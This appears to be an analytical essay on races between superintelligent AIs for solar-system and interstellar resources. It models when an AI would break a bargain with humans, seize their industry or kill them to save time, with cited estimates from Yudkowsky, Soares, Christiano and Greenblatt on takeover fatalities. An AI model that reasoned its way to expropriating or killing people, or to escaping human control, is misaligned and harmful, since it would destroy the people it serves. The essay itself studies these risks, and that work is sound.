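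How much a race would use up also depends on how far craft can fly. If they can fly directly from home to every galaxy, only resources near home can fuel the race. Two rivals might burn all of their home galaxy to win a billion others, but that would use up only about a billionth of the total. The race would waste half of everything only if it started again at each stage, with the winners of each galaxy burning half of it to compete for the next. Wei Dai thought this could happen if craft couldn't stay competitive on flights longer than, say, ten times the average distance between neighboring galaxies.

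Ord, who also joined the discussion, used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of a galaxy's resources. After spending time on the question, he lowered his credence to about 30%. He had noticed that Hanson's papers didn't estimate the loss, and pointed out that it could be less than a millionth of the resources if settlers mainly burned the starlight emitted during the race. Like Armstrong and Sandberg, he thought settlers would probably need too few hops within a galaxy for selection to turn them into locusts, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies.

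Ord allowed that rivals might waste a great deal in some other way, such as sending more and more craft to fight over each new star system. He thought we still know little about this and have no strong arguments either way. His 30% seems reasonable, perhaps slightly high, since large waste requires both a contest that rewards extra craft almost without limit and a way to use up stars much faster than they burn naturally.

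A low estimate of the share of the cosmos a race would burn is less reassuring for people who live where the race starts, because each rival is willing to burn more of its home for a larger prize. If the prize is a billion galaxies, even a contest with *q* = 0.00001 would lead both players to burn everything they own in Galaxy 1.

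## The race between rival AIs before anyone leaves the solar system

A competitor in the race to colonize space might use up everything it owns at home to win a large enough prize, but only if a rival is close enough to win it instead. Distant aliens are almost never that close, but two AIs on the same planet, each with factories that build more factories, could be so close that a delay of a few weeks matters. How impatient this makes them depends on how fast their industry grows and how nearly equal they are.

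### Why a late start lasts

Suppose an AI's machines double every year. A machine that arrives a year late is then worth half as much, which is an effective discount rate of 100% a year. At that rate, the AI gains from keeping a bargain that supplies machines only if each year's delivery is worth at least as much as everything it could seize at once. It would keep the bargain in the opening example, which has a patience threshold of 5%, only if its machines took more than 14 years to double.

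The growth rate is a minimum, because a rival might also take the site where a late machine would have worked. (If human deliveries doubled every year as well, the AI could afford to wait for them, but people can't increase their work that fast.)

An AI without rivals would also prefer to build machines sooner, but it would lose almost nothing by filling the solar system a month later. With a rival, a month's delay affects who gets the solar system. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate stay in the same ratio, so a side that starts 5% smaller is still 5% smaller when someone claims the last free asteroid.

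The gap could even widen, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research institute in Oxford. If AI can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn its output into more labor, and its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. The essay's simplest equation for this is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* sets the pace. Under this equation, an economy that starts 5.6% smaller than its rival is 37% smaller once the rival has grown tenfold, and 86% smaller once the rival has grown a hundredfold.

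### How fast an automated economy could double

Several recent estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated economy at around a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do the work humans do at a competitive price, and that no other technology improves. Today's economy grows slowly in part because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

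Growth would then depend on how quickly machinery can make more machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder used US government data on what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it holds to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if all their output went into expansion. After allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, he found that this economy would double every nine months if factories never stopped, and every 1.2 years if they ran at a less extreme pace. If its owners consumed some of the output, doubling would take between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

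A superintelligence would probably abandon methods designed around human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes that it would drop offices and payroll systems, replace durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner, and bring back older methods that used more labor and less equipment. Under these assumptions, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Beyond that, construction delays become a serious limit. Suppose each unit of machinery produces *a* units of new machinery a year, and each new unit takes *τ* years to start work. The growth rate *λ* then satisfies

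*λ* = *a* · *e*^(−*λτ*).

If *a* is 1 and the delay is six months, machinery grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year. Tripling its productivity raises the rate only to 145%, because new machines still sit idle for six months.

Some estimated doubling times are much shorter. One commenter on Binder's work calculated that a machine shop built at a fifth of normal scale could double in five weeks, since most industrial processes finish sooner when the equipment is smaller. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* considers solar power systems that last only one year but take so little energy to build that the power supply could double every ten days to a month. Binder does not conclude that the whole economy could grow that fast, because robots and computer chips need longer supply chains. But these figures make Hanson's older conjecture of a two-week doubling time seem less extreme.

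Other evidence points to a slower start. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. Existing suppliers of high-precision reducers, one of the components, could make enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Binder's maximum growth rate also falls, to a doubling about every 17 months, if today's solar panels replace fossil fuels.

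One commenter thought chip factories might limit growth, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, but had not studied them in detail. Another commenter asked who would want so many goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. The best answer was that an arms race has no natural limit on spending. If so, the rivalry that makes speed valuable would also create demand for the goods.

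Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder argues that they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Rival superintelligences would already be able to automate everything, so a year seems a reasonable estimate for them. It may even be cautious, since they would also invent better machines.

### What a lost month costs

Suppose two equally large AIs double in size every year and one loses a month of growth, perhaps because it has promised not to touch a power station. It is then 2^(−1/12), or about 0.944, times the size of its rival. If they divide the rest of the solar system in proportion to size, the delayed AI's share falls from 50% to 0.944/1.944, or about 48.6%, but if the larger AI takes everything, the delayed one gets nothing.

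The cost rises quickly if industry grows faster:

| Doubling time | Relative size after losing a month | Share in a proportional contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 0.97 | 49.3% |
| 1 year | 0.944 | 48.6% |
| 4 months | 0.84 | 45.7% |
| 5 weeks | 0.55 | 35% |
| 2 weeks | 0.22 | 18% |

Even at yearly doubling, the AI would lose nearly 3% of what it would otherwise have had, which is a large loss for a patient agent. A full year's delay would cut its share from a half to a third.

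A promise can also slow an AI's growth continuously. Binder gives the example of two equal countries, one of which reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. A small reduction in growth has a similar effect if it lasts long enough. Suppose an AI gives humans 1% of its output while its rival doubles in size 44 times, enough to go from today's power use to the Sun's total power. The AI ends up 26% smaller than its rival, with about 42% of their combined output.

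If the AI instead leaves humans a fixed reserve worth 1% of its starting resources, it stays only 1% smaller than its rival, and its share is 49.7%. Humans who want their bargain to survive the race inside the solar system should therefore ask for a fixed reserve now and wait until later to ask for any share of the growth.

### How a small lead could become total

A contest within the solar system is unlikely to be purely proportional. Sunlight is hard to share because collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, expects rivals to respond by building closer and closer to the Sun until their collectors overheat or melt. Whoever has the best design might then get nearly all the light. Raw material is easier to share because it is spread across many asteroids, moons and planets.

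The balance between attack and defense also matters. If defense is strong, each side can keep what it claims first, even against a slightly larger rival. But if attack is strong, a small lead in energy might be enough to destroy the other side's machines. Stone thinks defenders would have about a fivefold advantage in a war between two star systems with fully developed solar power, but he expects earlier fights between spacecraft to favor attackers. One participant in *Could space debris block access to outer space?* similarly argued that conflict in space strongly favors attack because debris from one collision causes others. The race within the solar system would therefore happen largely under the conditions that most favor attack, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

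Secrecy has the same effect, because rivals can't respond to a project they haven't noticed. In one of Stone's examples, someone invests $500 million in solar collectors that power the building of more collectors. After four years the collecting area is about 80 times larger, so a rival who finds out only then must invest $40 billion to catch up. The builder could pass the project off as asteroid mining, though Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and then only for a short time. A commenter doubted even that, because much of the technology doesn't exist yet and developing it would take an effort too large to hide.

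A leader might also try to keep rivals from leaving Earth by filling orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that about a million tons of debris, of the sizes and at the altitudes that most obstruct launches, could make conventional launches infeasible. Nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects orbit Earth today. But better shielding could protect spacecraft from much of the debris, and nobody could release thousands of tons of it quickly or secretly.

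Weapons in orbit might not work much better. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) concluded that the missile interceptors the United States plans to put in space would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures. This is some evidence that a blockade would not be easy, but it concerns today's states, and a superintelligence might be better both at blockading and at getting through a blockade.

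### Earth, the Sun or the stars

Stone divides competition for the long-term future into three stages. Rivals first compete for control of Earth, through the most powerful AI or machines that copy themselves. If nobody wins, they compete for the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If there is still no winner, they compete for the galaxy. Stone thinks the first stage is about 70% likely to determine the long-term future, the second about 30% likely, and the third has almost no chance of doing so.

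Stone gives the galaxy so little weight because the Sun is the best place to launch from. Suppose one side sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, a nearby star system, to build its first swarm there, while its rival builds one around the Sun. The journey alone would probably take the first side about a century, and by then the rival could have used the Sun's power to send craft to thousands of stars. If lasers at home push the first side's craft, the rival could also block them.

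One commenter thought the contest might end even earlier, because Earth has room for so much growth that one side could gain an overwhelming advantage without going to space. Stone replied that no economy on Earth could match a Dyson swarm, so a country that trails on Earth might still win by investing heavily in space. But he admitted he would be scared if he controlled a swarm and someone on Earth had a superintelligence.

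Another commenter challenged the idea that anyone would get a long head start. The commenter argued that anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, and that every side with the technology would start at once because a year's delay would be decisive. That seems right for rivals who already have the technology, and it makes a close race more likely.

For humans, the timing of the contest matters more than its location. If superintelligences settle it on Earth, humans will still hold many of the resources they could use to grow. A contest for the Sun would give the superintelligences more room, but its early stages would still depend on machines built on or launched from Earth.

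### Why the hurry ends

Growth of this kind cannot continue for long. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so power use can double only about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's total output. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year, 15 years at one every four months, and less than two years at one every two weeks. Faster growth makes the rivals more impatient, but it also brings them to the limit sooner.

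A late delivery loses value more slowly as growth slows. Once the economy takes 20 years to double, the discount rate from growth alone is about 3.5% a year, which is low enough to sustain the opening bargain.

A late start does lasting damage only if the rivals are still competing for the same unclaimed resources. Forethought notes that a country with a technological lead may lose it once technology stops improving and others catch up. But if the country has used its lead to claim most of the solar system, its advantage becomes permanent. If two AIs had firmly divided the Sun's light in advance, the one that started a month late would fill its share a month later and lose almost nothing.

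If neither side has won and they have no such division, the next race begins when growth slows. Hanson's racers wait until then to leave, so both sides might launch at about the same time. Rivals in the same solar system are so close together that a side launching a year late could lose nearly everything. A bargain would therefore be under pressure until both sides had launched or one had won.

### When one AI is far ahead

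There may be no home race at all if one AI gets far enough ahead. A single decision-maker with no rival able to defy it is called a singleton, and it would have almost no reason to hurry. But a leader can become much more patient well before it reaches that point. Suppose both sides double every year and the contest is proportional. The table gives the fraction of its own share that each side would lose if it alone waited another year:

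| Leader's head start | Leader's share | Leader's loss from a year's delay | Follower's loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 years | 80% | 17% | 44% |
| 5 years | 97% | 3% | 49% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

A leader with a five-year head start loses less than 5% by waiting, while its rival loses almost half of the little it has. So the trailing AI has the stronger reason to break a promise to humans. In a winner-take-all contest, a leader would lose nothing by waiting until its rival was about to catch up.

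A large lead is plausible partly because AI can speed up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that progress could feed on itself if doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. It sees a good chance of this, though other limits would eventually stop the process. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Spying would become harder because AIs rather than people would hold the important secrets.

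An essay by James Tillman (Forethought, November 2026) could support the same view. Some recent AI models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. A laboratory could therefore use a lot of computing power on one important problem, such as finding better algorithms, and outsiders might not see how far ahead it was.

The United States also has a huge lead in getting to space. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026), the company has launched over 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. Forethought's podcast discussed why this could give the United States around 99% of launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. If each side's number of machines in space started in proportion to its launch capacity and then doubled every year,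 a 99-to-1 lead would equal a head start of about 6.6 years.

But a country can lead in rockets without any one AI leading the others. Two AIs in the same country might compete for the same rockets, and a rival could jam or hack the rockets or strike the launch sites. China might also pull ahead in industry on Earth. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

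The best reason to expect close rivals is that technology spreads. Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. German factories, for example, would then build new robots, and the next generation would start out just as widely spread. Governments can restrict this. Binder notes that the United States briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release. But Forethought thinks stopping the spread would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that a country would also need over half of the world economy to outgrow everyone else.

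A single company would find it harder still. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before its rivals get equally good AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. The company would have to double its machinery every month to pass that in time. If it doubled its machinery only once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

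This makes a race with at least two serious competitors seem more likely than an immediate singleton, though a sudden advance in AI research could change that. Even an AI that was really ahead might not know how secure its lead was. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that it is ten years ahead and a 30% chance that a hidden rival is its equal. Waiting a year would then reduce what it expects to get by about 6%. That is enough to break a bargain with a 5% threshold, even if the hidden rival does not exist.

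## What taking humanity's resources would gain a racer

The opening example put the value of expropriation at 10 and the bargain's yield at 0.5 a year. The real figures depend heavily on when the AI chooses. Humans hold a tiny part of the solar system's energy and matter, but for now nearly all of its industry.

| What the AI might run short of | Earth's share of the solar system's supply |
|---|---|
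| Sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mass of any kind | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mass outside the Sun | 0.2% |
| Mass of the rocky planets | 50% |
| Factories and power stations | nearly 100% |

A mature civilization would get nearly all its energy from sunlight that never reaches Earth. Rock might be scarcer, because Earth holds half the mass of the rocky planets, but Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of mirrors needs only Mercury, which has an eighteenth of Earth's mass. The last row matters far more to an AI that has just started to expand.

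### Would a superintelligence give up so little?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would not spare humanity just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap so that light still reached Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

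Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would solve this. Arnault won't pay $77 for a cookie, however much he enjoys it, if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that Europeans would have gained more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. For ordinary goods, then, *b* is positive only if humans make better use of Earth's sunlight than the AI could.

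He also doubts that an AI would settle for a few gigawatts, because a company whose AI wanted so little would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which makes Earth's sunlight a smaller share of its resources by a factor of about 10²⁰. Another noted that Arnault has given roughly 0.1% of his wealth to charity. Neither reply gives a reason why the AI would want humans around, and Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system isn't one. He adds that if an AI did want people alive, 800 gigawatts would power every human body. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

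A better reply is that taking humanity's resources might not be worth the trouble. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would spend more on the occupation than it gained. One commenter argued that an AI might likewise lose more by fighting people and alarming other AIs than it would gain from human atoms. Others answered that tiny machines could kill everyone using almost no resources, and that extra energy in the first years would let the AI send more probes sooner. How much that matters depends on what the AI loses by being late.

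### What sparing people costs in time

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use the biosphere as well as the Sun. By his rough estimate, burning a square meter of living things releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that ratio holds for all land, the biosphere contains enough energy to supply the world for about 40 years at today's rate of use, but the Sun emits more than that in a ten-thousandth of a second. Burning the biosphere could therefore speed up a young AI but would make little difference to a mature one.

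In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He thought that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by more like a month than a year. Greenblatt similarly estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

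The delay would come mostly from limits on what the AI could do on Earth. Every use of energy ends in waste heat, and Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use simple models to work out how this restricts life on Earth-like planets. A rough calculation shows when it would matter here. After six doublings of today's energy use, the heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and would warm the planet more than half as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. After ten doublings, the extra heating would be more than nine times that of doubled carbon dioxide. (Solar panels on the ground add less, because Earth would have absorbed most of that light anyway.)

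At one doubling a year, the AI therefore has about six years before its own heat becomes a serious danger to people. It could then put new factories in space. If this slowed its growth by 5% for 20 months, it would lose one month, but if it grew at half speed for two years, it would lose a year. An estimate of a month assumes that moving industry off Earth would slow growth only slightly.

Restrictions of this kind may be bearable. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder discussed why industry could double about once a year even under heavy regulation, and why scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Later, the AI would also have to keep its solar collectors from overheating Earth, since they would radiate heat even if they left a gap for sunlight. The commenter who raised this problem thought a shield might solve it with few extra resources.

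Killing people could also take time. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argues that humans would fight desperately rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and would either defeat the AI early or drive it to exterminate them. A fight would reduce *D*, and could make it negative if it lasted longer than the delay the AI wanted to avoid. But an AI that already planned to wreck Earth would have a reason to strike first if it expected people to resist.

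### Sparing lives and respecting property

An AI could keep everyone alive and still take everything they own. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would use even less, and keeping only copies of their minds on computers might use about a trillionth.

One reader of his notes imagined an AI that values human lives but not human property. It counts each person killed as a loss of 1. It values a star at 1,000 if it uses the star itself, and at 10 if humans do. This AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would not give them a single star to use as they liked.

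Early in a race, property is much more expensive to respect than life, because human factories are exactly what a young AI needs. If its industry doubles every year, seizing them gives it the following head start:

| Human-owned industry, relative to the AI's | Head start from seizing it |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 3.5 years |
| Equal | 1 year |
| A tenth | 7 weeks |
| A hundredth | 5 days |
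| A thousandth | 13 hours |

If human industry stays the same size, the AI moves down one row about every 3.3 years. If seizing human property would gain the AI a year at the start, the same seizure would gain it about half a day ten years later. Humans' property is therefore in most danger early on, while they still own a large part of the economy.

Human labor could give the AI a reason to wait. Suppose people's work is worth $50 trillion a year, roughly half of today's world output, and they own the world's $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose also that the AI would receive everything they produced, and that they would stop working if it seized the capital. The patience threshold is then 50/400, or 12.5% a year. These assumptions favor waiting, but an AI whose machines double every year would still rather seize the capital.

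The answer might be different at the beginning. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, before robots replace them, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If human work became ten times as productive without much more capital, the threshold would be 125%, and the bargain would hold, even at yearly doubling, until robots could do the work.

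An AI with no rivals would lose very little by growing later, so nearly any other reason to keep its promise could outweigh the head start it would get from taking humanity's resources.

### Is humanity kindling?

Hanson compares racers to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He describes each oasis as a mixture of resources. Some asteroids might combine useful elements with plenty of sunlight, while others lack both. Colonists begin with whatever allows the fastest growth, then turn to poorer resources as the best run out. In the earlier illustration, they leave once growth falls below 22% a year, or a doubling about every three years.

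A racer could quickly use what humans own to expand. Factories, power stations and refined metal are ready to use, and land can hold solar panels that soon generate as much energy as it took to make them. People themselves would add to its growth slowly, because a human population takes decades to double, far too long for a racer that wants more workers. Their bodies would also provide little material, since all eight billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a cubic kilometer of water.

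Earth itself is a very large store of matter, but lifting all of it out of the planet's gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. That is more than 400 billion years of today's energy use, or about a week of the Sun's full output. A young racer would not have that much energy. It would once it had finished its swarm of solar collectors, but by then it would be short of sunlight rather than rock, so taking Earth apart would probably not help it double in three years.

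A racer might therefore leave most of Earth in place and still kill everyone on it, because the resources it would use to start expanding are on the surface, where people live.

In Hanson's model, the cutoff for which resources are worth collecting equals the discount rate, so a patient AI, with a rate near zero, would find even the slowest ones worth collecting. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that this mass could be used for computing. Patience therefore gives an AI more reason to keep a bargain, but it also makes more resources worth seizing.

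### The break-even benefit

To compare the three races, suppose that breaking the bargain gains the AI some time and nothing else. If delay lowers the value of what it has at a continuous rate *r*, a delay of Δ years loses it this share of the total:

*D* = 1 − *e*^(−*r*Δ).

Keeping the bargain is worthwhile if *b*, the benefit humans provide, is at least *r* times *D*. For short delays, this threshold is about *r*²Δ, so doubling the discount rate *r* quadruples the benefit humans must provide.

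In the table, *D* and *b* are shares of everything the AI would have if it lost no time.

| Race | Discount rate per year | Loss from a one-month delay | *b* needed per year: one-day delay | One-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 69% | 5.6% | 0.13% | 3.9% | 35% |
| Frontier | 22% | 1.8% | 0.013% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Alien | 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

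The home figures assume yearly doubling, which is a continuous rate of 69%, or 100% compounded once a year. The frontier rate comes from the illustration with invented inputs and applies only to an AI that wants what frontier colonists want. The alien rate is a round number for an AI that has no closer rival and has finished growing at home. Every row assumes that the benefit is constant and permanent, that it is discounted at the rate shown, and that the AI loses nothing by seizing human resources.

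In the home race, a bargain that delays the AI by a month has to bring in 3.9% of its holdings every year. The $50 trillion of human labor would be enough until the AI's machines were worth about $1,300 trillion, a little over three times the world's present capital. An AI whose holdings doubled every year would soon pass that point. If the bargain delayed the AI by a full year, the same labor would be enough only while it owned less than about $145 trillion.

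In a race against aliens, the benefit humans would need to provide is a tiny share of an enormous total. Suppose the AI expects to reach ten million galaxies with 100 million stars each. A month's delay would then lose it about 80,000 stars. To make up for this, humans would have to provide about 0.00008 of a star's lifetime value every year. The light that reaches Earth in a year is less than 10⁻¹⁹ of what the Sun emits in its lifetime, so it is hard to see how goods made with that light could be worth enough.

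So Yudkowsky seems right about trade in goods, even if the AI is extremely patient. If sparing humans delays the AI at all, humans must offer something that becomes more valuable to it as its territory grows.

### Benefits that can leave Earth

Information could be valuable everywhere the AI goes. In the illustration, a radio message sent to a frontier 1,000 light-years away would take about 1,700 years to catch up. Hanson's racers wouldn't object to the wait, because they don't discount returns that keep up with the wave. If the only discount on the information were the alien rate of one part in a billion a year, the benefit needed to justify a one-month delay at the frontier would fall from 0.4% a year to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

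But an AI could easily copy every book and genome it wanted and then break its promise, so only what living humans go on producing counts toward *b*. Simulated humans might replace even that. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter imagined a future AI explaining that they would serve its research far better than real humans while using absurdly few resources.

A reputation for sparing humans is harder to replace, because only one civilization made the AI. Another commenter suggested that the AI might one day meet an alien superintelligence, or discover that it lives in a simulation. The alien, or whoever runs the simulation, might judge the AI by how it treated its makers.

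Suppose such a meeting has a 1% chance of happening, the other side has a 0.1% chance of caring, and its good opinion would be worth 0.01% of everything the AI has. The expected gain is then one part in a billion. That is about twelve times what the AI would lose by delaying a month in a race against aliens, but tens of millions of times less than it would lose from the same delay in the home race. These probabilities are invented, and the argument has other weaknesses. The AI might fake the evidence, or the aliens might regard humans as no more able to bargain than rocks.

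### How much the AI would have to care

The AI might also care slightly about humans for their own sake. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on causes such as animals and the environment. He sees many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values.

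Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from deals with others. He puts the chance of a motivation above one part in a thousand at perhaps 30%. One reader of his notes put the chance that such an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

The amount of delay such a preference can justify depends on the type of contest. (This matters less if humans supply machines for the race, because the AI only has to check whether the deliveries make up for the lost time.) The next table assumes two equal AIs that double every year, and shows how much of its expected prize one of them loses if it alone is late. As before, *q* measures how strongly extra effort affects the result.

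| Delay | *q* = 0.1 | Proportional (*q* = 1) | *q* = 10 | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| 1 month | 0.3% | 2.9% | 28% | 100% |
| 1 year | 3.5% | 33% | 99.8% | 100% |

In the proportional contest, an AI that would give up a thousandth of everything to keep people alive would accept a delay of about 25 hours. One that would give up only a millionth would accept about a minute and a half. With no rivals except distant aliens, the first AI would wait a million years and the second a thousand. In the winner-take-all contest, even an AI that cared a great deal about people might gain nothing by waiting to spare them, since the rival that won would then decide what happened to them.

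Keeping humans alive may also take more resources as the race goes on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished between caring a little and caring enough. If a fast-growing economy is taking Earth apart, air and food are no longer freely available, and an AI that would give up a few resources to keep someone alive might not give up enough to build them a habitat in space.

Christiano and Greenblatt both accept that a race could overwhelm an AI's small preference for sparing humanity. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt makes exceptions for an uncoordinated industrial race and for an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. The loss is far above that threshold in the home and frontier races and far below it in the alien race.

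Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over and more likely to accept deals with humans. That is reasonable if the AI just prefers earlier rewards, but less reassuring if it is hurrying to win a race. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, humanity's fate would depend mainly on what that AI wanted.

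An AI that spared humans in the home race would lose so much because it alone would be delayed. Christiano notes that going a few days faster gains society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, though it can greatly increase one side's share. If both AIs in the proportional contest lost the same month, each would give up only about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of its prize, roughly 350 million times less than if it lost the month alone.

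## Whether racers could agree to slow down

Rivals would lose almost nothing if they all delayed together, so those that could bind each other to wait would have little reason to break a promise to humans to save time. But the agreement would have to bind everyone able to leave the solar system, and keep binding them after they left. AIs that trusted each other might also see no reason to include humans in the agreement.

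### Catching deserters

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson describes a limited period, starting when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible, in which settlers could still coordinate. While the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, people there can respond to an unauthorized colony by sending a later fleet that is richer and more advanced. Once growth and invention slow, the later fleet is no better than the colonists' own, and the colonists have a head start. Long-range weapons don't solve this, because a distant target can dodge by moving unpredictably. When enough settlers with different aims are far enough away, people near Earth can no longer use threats or rewards to make them slow down.

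The overtaking rule from *Space races* gives a rough idea of how quickly this period could end. Suppose home launches a faster craft ten years after a deserter leaves:

| Deserter's speed (share of light speed) | Pursuer's speed | Distance from home when it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 13 light-years |
| 95% | 99% | 235 light-years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 light-years |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 11,100 light-years |
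| 99.99% | 99.99% | Never |

Deserters who stop to build are easier to catch. In the earlier illustration, seeds fly at half the speed of light to oases 60 light-years away, and the colonists stay there for 27 years before launching again. A pursuer at 99% of light speed could leave 86 years after the seeds and still arrive before the next launch.

In Hanson's 1998 model, racers prefer to stay home until growth there starts to slow, which is also when those still at home begin to lose the ability to overtake anyone who has left. Rivals would therefore need a working agreement by the time industry in the solar system matures. If that industry doubles every year, it would mature about 44 years after it starts to expand.

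The agreement would also have to last. Hanson imagines an extreme case in which a central government stays strong for a million years, while every colonist works to keep unusual aims from appearing in its neighbors, its descendants and its own future self. Such a government could slow settlement as much as it wanted.

### Outrunning the law

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider how police might pursue criminals in deep space, or how a powerful group might restrain a weaker one. They assume that each group can turn new resources into more factories and copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Under these assumptions, escape is relatively easy for any reasonably large group that can travel in space. They expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of light speed or to expand everywhere and claim as much as possible.

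An authority could also prevent escape by expanding everywhere first. If it wanted slow settlement, it might therefore have to send guards quickly to every star and then leave the stars unused. This need not take much matter, since one small asteroid could supply a replicator for every star in the Milky Way.

Distance makes settlers harder to govern. An article in Nautilus asks what use a government would be if its police took three weeks to respond to a robbery. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that the difficulty depends on the distance. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and those to nearby stars would take years or decades, which it compares to the delays in ancient empires. It argues that only delays of millennia or more would seriously weaken control. That seems right for an agreement between AIs still in the solar system.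 Guards who already had their instructions would also not need to wait for orders.

A simpler policy would be to let nobody leave. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that a world government might ban interstellar settlement because independent colonies could undo its limits on competition, population growth and changing values. But the ban would fail if even one group escaped and kept expanding, no matter how many others were stopped.

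The risk rises quickly with the number of places to guard. Suppose each settled star system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of letting such a group escape. A single system then has a 90% chance of holding everyone for 10,000 years, but the chance that a hundred systems all do so is about one in 22,000. One reader of Hanson's post doubted that any ban could be complete, since thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea.

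Escape also becomes easier to hide as industry grows. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter craft weighs 5 kg at launch. Getting it to 99% of light speed would take nearly two days of the world's current energy use, which would be hard to hide. Once collectors surround the Sun, the same launch would take less than ten billionths of a second of their output.

### Three ways to escape competition

According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defense could each, in principle, stop competition from determining the future.

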